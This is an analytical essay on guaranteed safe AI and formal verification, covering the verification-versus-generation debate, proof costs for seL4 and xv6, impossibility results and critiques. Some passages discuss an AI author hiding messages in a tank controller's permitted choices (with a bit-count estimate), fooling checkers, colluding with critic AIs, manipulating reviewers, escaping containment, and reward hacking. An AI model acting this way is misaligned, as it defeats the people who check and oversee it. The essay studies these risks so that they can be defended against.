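Most work can't be checked by anything like Wheeler's comparison of two files, and AI safety researchers disagree about how well people can judge work they could not have done themselves. Paul Christiano thinks that checking is much easier than making in nearly every field. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to think of one, and testing whether a graphics chip works is much easier than building it. On this view, people can hand much AI safety research to AI systems.

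John Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that most things in his house, from the keyboard to the fridge, are worse than they need to be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate safety research to get work with similar hidden flaws, because they don't know what to look for.

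Wentworth's clearest counterexample to Christiano's rule is that writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Christiano replied that a customer doesn't need such a method, because they can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Similarly, a customer who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches high and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches high can ask for a higher one.

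Wentworth answered that a dishonest author would look for cases that fool the customer, who then wouldn't know to send them back. Christiano thought that somebody else could usually point out the trick. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but easy to confirm a correct claim that it has a particular one, if necessary by attacking the program. He looked at entries from a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that lay people could quickly recognise the trick once somebody explained it. Wentworth was not persuaded, because people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that are too hard to recognise.

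Another participant objected that the faults in Wentworth's fridge show only that checking is hard. To show that checking is harder than making, Wentworth would have to argue that designing a better fridge from scratch is easier than finding the faults in this one. This is a fair defence of Christiano's rule, but a safety guarantee needs more than the rule, because an inspector who finds faults far more easily than he could design a fridge may still miss the one that starts a fire.

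Formal proofs change the dispute because whoever writes the program must also supply a proof that it stops, and the customer only has to check that proof. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested asking AI systems for proofs and noted that this was much like Dalrymple's agenda. In reply to a similar idea, Wentworth said that if an AI gave him a proof that a certain fridge was the best one for him, he still wouldn't be able to judge it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct.

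Factual claims can also be hard to check. A reader of a paper claiming that a protein called FoxO controls inflammation after a type of skull surgery could look for signs of invented data, but the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to show whether the claim is true. An AI-written world model is full of claims like this. So Christiano is right about proofs, which the scheme makes easy to check, and Wentworth is closer to the truth about world models.

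*The Verification Horizon*, a study of how to reward coding agents in training, argues that AI-written code has become harder to verify than to write, because every check is only a stand-in for what people intended. Software once looked like Christiano's best case, because people can settle an argument by running the code.

### What the statement leaves open

Even if the proof, the specification and the world model are all correct, the AI system may still have a lot of freedom, because it can choose any design that satisfies the specification. It could choose a controller for the tank that keeps the water low whenever the fire brigade is likely to need it, or one that wears out the inlet valve by opening and shutting it every minute. Each design could come with a valid proof that the water never rises above 10 m.

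The author could also use this freedom to send messages without ever causing the tank to overflow. Whenever the level is at most 8 m, the controller may add any amount up to 1 m. If it can set the amount to the nearest centimetre, it has 101 choices, which can encode between six and seven bits of information. If it has this choice in half the minutes of a day, it can send nearly 4,800 bits, or about 600 characters of text, to anybody who can watch the inlet.

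An author may make a bad choice without ill will. *The Verification Horizon* also warns that training widens the gap between what a check tests and what people wanted, because a model rewarded for passing learns to do whatever the check fails to rule out.

Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one allowed. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it has at most one bit of influence. For the tank, the specification could require the controller to bring the level as close to 7 m as the inlet allows. From 6.2 m, the controller would have to add exactly 0.8 m, leaving no room to hide anything in its choices.

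If requiring a unique solution is too demanding, she suggests limiting how many solutions the specification allows. With 1,024 permitted designs, an author's choice among them carries only ten bits of information. This strongly limits hidden messages but only weakly limits harm, because the author can still choose a dangerous design if the specification permits one.

Requiring uniqueness also shifts work to whoever writes the specification. That person has to decide that 7 m is the right target, and if the target is bad, the only controller that meets the specification will be bad too. A critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would allow proofs of both correctness and uniqueness. That fraction may be large for control problems and arithmetic, but nobody can write a specification that only one new drug or city plan would satisfy.

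### When the author is dangerous before it finishes

Another version of the objection would remain even if every check were perfect. If only a system that could cause a catastrophe can write the world model, people face that danger while it works, before there is anything to check. For example, if the work takes two years and the system has a 1 per cent chance each month of escaping its developers' control, the chance that it escapes before finishing is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21 per cent.

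For formal proofs, this danger is smaller than Friendly AI researchers feared, because widely used commercial models can now write them. Such systems may also be able to write world models of tanks, but perhaps not of viruses or human behaviour, which people would need to address the worst dangers.

Ammann doesn't claim that the AI writing the models and proofs will be harmless. Her approach is meant for systems that could do more than significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, but could not discover and exploit new physics by calculation alone. She expects that some of these systems may be able to copy themselves to other computers, or to model and exploit the psychology of anyone who talks to them. AI systems have already got round limits their developers set. She proposes to contain the system and release only work that has passed the checks.

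Containment suits proofs very well, because they are checked by a program, which can't be persuaded or threatened. It suits specifications and world models less well, because people have to read them. A long file of definitions, names and comments gives the contained system many ways to influence the people who decide whether to trust it.

Some people reply that the dangerous systems are coming anyway, a judgement close to the one that led ARIA to cancel its plan to fund new capabilities. One participant in the forum dispute imagined AI systems twice as smart as people, which people might use to help align systems four times as smart. If the first systems are aligned, their help improves the odds. If they are not, people working alone would probably have failed too, so asking for help does little harm. This argument leaves out the possibility that a false guarantee could persuade people to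 deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

### Starting with what people can already check

Most replies to the circularity objection start with something people can trust without relying on the AI system's claims about it, then use that to justify trust in the next thing.

One proposal is to let weaker or narrower AI systems write the early parts of the models and proofs. This assumes that a system can be good enough to help without being dangerous, and that it stays narrow. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts the second assumption. He argues that as soon as somebody releases a tool, somebody else will ask it which action would be best and connect its answers to a robot, so only a trivial loop separates a tool from an agent.

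Developers can avoid that problem by never releasing the tool. Another problem is that narrowness helps with the proofs, which need the least trust of any part of the plan. A prover can work with only mathematical knowledge, but the system that writes the world model needs knowledge of the world. A weaker system would be less able to hide a trap in a world model, but it would probably leave more out by accident.

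People can also use each verified tool to build the next. They might start with a kernel short enough to read, use it to check a proof about a compiler, and then use that compiler to build the sandbox and the other programs the plan relies on. Candle shows that some of these links are possible. The method assumes that each tool's specification covers everything the next tool needs from it. If each link independently has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, a chain of 20 has only about an 82 per cent chance. A mistake near the start can also pass unnoticed down the chain, just as Thompson's compiler kept the number 11 as the code for a vertical tab after it was removed from the source. None of these tools measures the physical world, so the chain can't show that a world model is accurate.

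Independently trained AI systems could criticise one another's world models. This can help even if people don't trust the critics, because people can check the criticisms themselves. If a critic points out that nobody draws water at night, an engineer can confirm it from the water company's records, much as a security researcher can confirm a reported flaw by exploiting it. But it is weaker evidence when the critics find no problems. As one forum participant put it, fixing every problem that an AI reports doesn't give people reason to believe it when it says that everything is fine. Critics that learned from the same textbooks would probably all miss the neighbour's pipe, since no textbook mentions it. They could also cooperate with the AI that wrote the model, unless their developers keep them apart.

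Humans could review only the few statements on which everything else rests. This helps only if there really are few such statements and people can understand them without relying on the AI system that wrote them. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, discovered how easily the second condition can fail when he prepared to interview Ammann and her co-author Ben Goldhaber. He discussed their paper with OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of reading it from start to finish. GPT-4o went along with his initial misconceptions, and he stayed confused about important parts of the plan until his guests corrected him about half an hour into the interview. A reviewer who asks an AI system to explain its own world model likewise needs someone who already understands the model and can correct the reviewer's mistakes.

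Finally, people could begin where world models are already good. Ammann expects each application to be narrow, but she thinks a workflow that produces many of them could cover many areas. Securing critical infrastructure would also make it harder for malicious people or AI systems to cause havoc while the harder problems remain unsolved. This approach depends on the early successes reducing the risks that matter most, or at least allowing more time to solve the harder problems.

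Tegmark and Omohundro would instead set priorities by danger, protecting nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. The two orders overlap more than they seem to, because engineers can write the model of locks and software needed to protect a laboratory's doors and computers. Only the question of which viruses its machines may produce has to wait for better biology.

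Success with the easier models is also poor evidence about the harder ones. Ammann finds civil engineering encouraging. She said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s fell down within ten years, whereas engineers today can put the chance that a particular bridge will collapse below one in a million. But engineers learned part of what they know from the bridges that fell, and learning about engineered viruses from similar failures would be too dangerous.

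## What the plan could deliver and at what cost

A proved bound on harm holds only within its world model, so anyone judging the real controller has to add to that bound the chance that the proof rests on a mistake.

### Adding up the risks

Harm can come about in two ways. If the world model, the specification and the checker are all right, the chance of harm is at most the bound that the AI system proved. If at least one of them is wrong, anything might happen. So the total can't exceed this sum:

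risk of harm ≤ proved bound + chance that the model is wrong + chance that the specification is wrong + chance that the checker accepted a bad proof

Suppose, for illustration, that the proved bound is 1 in a million, the model and the specification each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the checker has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These add up to about 2 per cent, and a better proof would barely change the total.

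| What people improve | Total risk at most |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0101% |
| The proved bound falls to 1 in a billion | 2.0100% |
| The checker is never wrong | 2.0001% |
| The model is half as likely to be wrong | 1.5101% |
| The model and the specification are both half as likely to be wrong | 1.0101% |

The sum holds even if the errors are related, for instance because one AI system made the same mistake in the model and the specification. It is an upper limit because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Leaving rain out of the model matters only if it rains while the tank is nearly full.

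But people have to guess most of the inputs. Nobody can count wrong specifications the way engineers counted collapsed bridges, so the 1 per cent could easily be 0.1 or 10. The model's 1 per cent also has to cover the system's whole run. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each minute would reach that limit in about a week.

The terms in the sum match what people learned from seL4, a small operating-system kernel and the best-known example of verified software. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) list three ways a security proof can fail. The logic can be wrong, the assumptions can be unrealistic, or the property may not mean what people thought. They did not consider the first a problem for seL4, because the proof assistant Isabelle had checked every step. They were more cautious about the other two. For example, their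 theorem that seL4 keeps one program's secrets from another covers very little about timing, so a program might still leak a secret through how long it takes to do something.

### From person-years to tokens

In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of the kernel took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

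Klein and colleagues report that building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. Nine of the 20.5 went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 into the proofs about seL4 itself. The whole project cost $362 per line of code. They estimated that a team repeating the project would need 8 person-years to build and verify a new kernel.

Other totals circulate, but a post on the seL4 mailing list recommends the 2014 figures. The figure of 27 person-years in Ammann's call for cybersecurity proposals probably includes the later security proofs, which took another 4.1 person-years.

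Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*), two researchers at MIT, used AI agents (Claude Code) to prove properties of xv6, a Unix-like kernel of similar size, with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop their framework. That is less than 0.6 person-years, even if both of them worked on nothing else, weekends included. The proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for every line of the kernel.

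Klein and colleagues proved that seL4 keeps data confidential, which the xv6 proof doesn't cover. The xv6 proof covers power failures and several processor cores running at once, and it applies to the compiled program instead of the C code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also build on existing tools, including an official formal model of the RISC-V processor. Still, these differences don't look large enough to explain most of the gap in labour.

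The agents wrote about 235 million tokens, and the subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers. The real computing cost was probably much higher, because a subscription can cost far less than the same tokens at list price. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalizes economics papers in Lean, used tokens that would have cost about $16,400 at OpenAI's list prices, although they came with a $200-a-month subscription that its author got for free. Output made up an eighth of that $16,400, and two-thirds was for the model to reread text it had already processed. With the same mix of tokens and the same prices, the xv6 work would have cost roughly $56,000. seL4 cost about $3 million, at $362 a line.

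AI has reportedly reduced labour by similar amounts in other projects. Ilya Sergey formalized the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The checker stops one part of a program from changing data that another part is using. According to Lean, the formalization took 27 working days with Claude, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the repairs and routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

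Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports the most extreme figure. AI systems translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations faithful, with about 2 person-days of human work compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years. The larger figure is an estimate of work that nobody did, and the smaller one counts only the 15 hours that people spent on the six hardest statements, not the time spent building the tool that made the rest possible.

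For small tasks, a proof can take few extra tokens. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests models on real software issues, models used less than 6 per cent more tokens when they had to prove their work against a specification they already had. Specialised models can also make proofs cheaper. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that a small specialised model with five rounds of debugging proved 49 per cent of its tasks at $0.61 each, compared with 46 per cent at $8.04 each for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without debugging.

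*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the strongest economic claim. Its author designed and verified a network chip in a few weeks of evenings and weekends by directing many AI agents. The paper argues that proofs used to be an added burden on development, but that development at AI speed is unusable without them because nobody could rely on so much unverified code. The author is a formal-methods specialist and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results.

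### What now limits the work

In 2009 the main question was whether people could find the proof. For software in 2026, the main question is more often whether people can state and review what the AI system should prove, and whether they can model the computer or the world that the statement is about.

Writing the two formal descriptions of what the seL4 kernel should do took 7 person-months, and the proofs about seL4 took 11 person-years. If AI cut the proof work by a factor of 100 but didn't help with the descriptions, the total would fall from about 11.6 person-years to 0.7, a 17-fold reduction. Writing the descriptions would then be more than four-fifths of the work.

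Kaashoek and Zeldovich never had to read the proofs, but they designed much of the framework, the abstractions and the specifications. They sent the agents 6,058 prompts, nearly 60 a day, which together were about three times as long as their paper. They also had to decide what the main theorem should be. In its simplest case, if a user types "echo hello world", the computer may print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors in reply. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy this, so they ran xv6 and confirmed that it prints.

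They wrote their own models of the shared memory, the disk and the other devices, and the theorem holds only as far as those models are right. The attempt to prove xv6 correct exposed a bug even in the official model of the processor, which many experts had had a chance to examine.

For some of the papers in *EconCSLib*, the agents and Lean have finished their part. A person who can read Lean still has to confirm that the formal statements match the papers. *EconCSLib* calls this step expensive and says it is an open question how projects like this will find enough people to do it.

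Theorem Labs avoids some of this. For each statement in the original textbook, its tool generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so people review the generator once instead of reviewing 1,276 specifications. The method could also work for speeding up or reorganising existing code, where the old program defines what the new one should do, though it would carry over any bugs. It doesn't help with a new controller for a tank, because no earlier version shows what "safe" means.

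The terms in the risk sum take different amounts of work to lower. People can lower the checker's term in minutes by running a second kernel. Lowering the specification's term requires time from reviewers who understand both the subject and the formal language. The model's term takes the longest to lower because it often requires new measurements.

Under Ammann's call, a team of two to four people can spend up to £200,000 on computing in an eight-week sprint. If each person costs £100,000 a year, four people cost about £62,000 over the same period, so a team could spend about three times as much on computing as on people. The red team gets one week of each sprint to attack and can watch the other team's work during the weeks before.

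### Two impossibility results

Two papers argue that mathematics limits what such guarantees can achieve. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem that a person can solve with a proof.

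Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop, and let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "always stops", G runs forever; otherwise, G stops at once.

1. If A answered "always stops", G would run forever and the answer would be false. A safe system therefore never gives that answer about G.
2. Since A doesn't give that answer, G stops.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2, so they have a proof that G stops. A can never give that answer, so A is not an AGI.

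This version assumes that A always gives a verdict, but the full proof doesn't. Building a system that can handle G doesn't help, because the new system has its own G. Allowing approximate answers doesn't help either. Even if A's probabilities only have to be right to within 0.25, A has to abstain on some program that stops with probability at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a safe and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

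In guaranteed safe AI, nobody trusts the prover, so the theorem doesn't apply to the prover alone. It does apply to the prover and the kernel together if people assume that whatever the kernel accepts is true, so there will be safe programs that the pair can never certify. But G is one of them only because it runs the pair on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, which no sensibly designed tank controller does. The AI system also writes the controller, so it can choose a design that it can prove safe. A gatekeeper would refuse some harmless actions, which would reduce usefulness but not safety.

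The result is a bigger problem for Friendly AI, in which an AI had to prove things about successors that reason the way it does. MIRI had already run into a similar obstacle with Löb's theorem. The result also rules out trusting one AI system, with no checker, to settle every safety question that a person could settle.

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) measures the information in a string of symbols by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits usually have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

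Hasan proves that, for any large enough number n, a sound formal system cannot prove that a particular string both complies with a policy and has complexity above n. Suppose it could do so for n equal to one million. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found one for such a string, and print the string. If this program took 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down one million, the string would have a complexity of at most about 10,020. But the system had proved that its complexity was above a million, so the system would not be sound.

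Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it rules out only proofs that a behaviour is both compliant and above that complexity. For example, a log of a million tank levels picked at random between 0 and 10 m is very complex, but a simple program can read it once and certify that no level is above 10 m. A fixed system can't prove that the log is as complex as it is, but keeping the tank from flooding doesn't require knowing that.

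The older work of Gödel and Turing still shows that no fixed formal system can prove every true statement about programs. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of expecting one verifier to recognise all good outputs. Guaranteed safe AI already works in much this way, since it requires a certificate with each system.

### Whether formal proofs deserve priority

If mathematics doesn't rule the plan out, the remaining dispute is about how much effort it deserves. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that he says about a million developers use. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants safety research to include it, but he thinks its advocates make three claims too strongly.

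The first is that people could verify large models directly. Even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools, and a proof that treats the model's rounded arithmetic as exact wouldn't apply to the model. Ammann largely agrees but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't try to prove things about the insides of large models.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a world model only moves the problem rather than solving it, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, which means listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't.

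The risk sum partly supports him, because no proof removes the model's term. But attempting a proof can reveal what a list of threats leaves out. The xv6 proof exposed 11 bugs in the kernel, including some that would crash it. This advantage disappears when nobody can write the model, as with new viruses, and his advice is better in those cases.

The third claim is that verified software could replace general AI. He expects hand-written or AI-written code to keep falling short of machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using machine learning and will have to deal with its risks some other way.

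Some people who work on formal methods for AI security accept most of this and still give the work priority. They regard a proved component as one imperfect layer of defence among several. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but attackers can still exploit differences between the specification and the real world. If a proved layer fails 2 per cent of the time and an independent second layer fails 10 per cent of the time, both fail together 0.2 per cent of the time. This group particularly wants to harden software that many other systems depend on, such as SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would then have a harder time taking over other machines.

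Omohundro would rather close the gap between specification and world than settle for layers. People are partly doing this for computers. The first seL4 proof stopped at the C code, and a further two person-years of work extended it to the compiled program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from the compiled program and a detailed model of the processor, so they don't have to trust a compiler. The goal of Ammann's call is to go further, down to the design of the chip. Each step moves the gap lower and leaves less for an attacker to use, but the physical chip may still differ from its design. Nobody has written down the lower levels for a virus or a crowd of people.

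Ammann argues that guaranteed safe AI is worth serious investment alongside other approaches, and that no criticism she has met shows otherwise. She doesn't claim that it will certainly work or that it solves every AI risk. One of her arguments is that AI tools for finding bugs help attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof permanently removes whole classes of bugs. Proofs about software could address only the share of cyberattack damage that doesn't depend on phishing, tampered suppliers or similar tricks. She puts that share at 30 to 40 per cent of a total that runs to trillions of pounds a year.

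She also thinks certificates could help rivals cooperate. Two countries that distrust each other might agree to limit how much computing power goes into training an AI model, and each could check the other's certificate without seeing any secrets. But the certificates would be based on hardware readings, so both sides would have to trust the hardware.

One critic is frustrated that advocates discuss well-understood, closed systems when arguing that the plan is feasible, but powerful general AI when arguing that it matters. He concedes that different people often make these arguments. The complaint is fair, but it applies to some parts of Ammann's case more than others. Her £20 million funding call is a cheap way to test whether AI can make critical software much safer, and judging by cost figures from 2026, it has a good chance of success. A rule requiring developers to supply safety proofs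 before deploying general AI systems would be much harder to justify now, because nobody can yet write the models those proofs would need for most of what the systems do.
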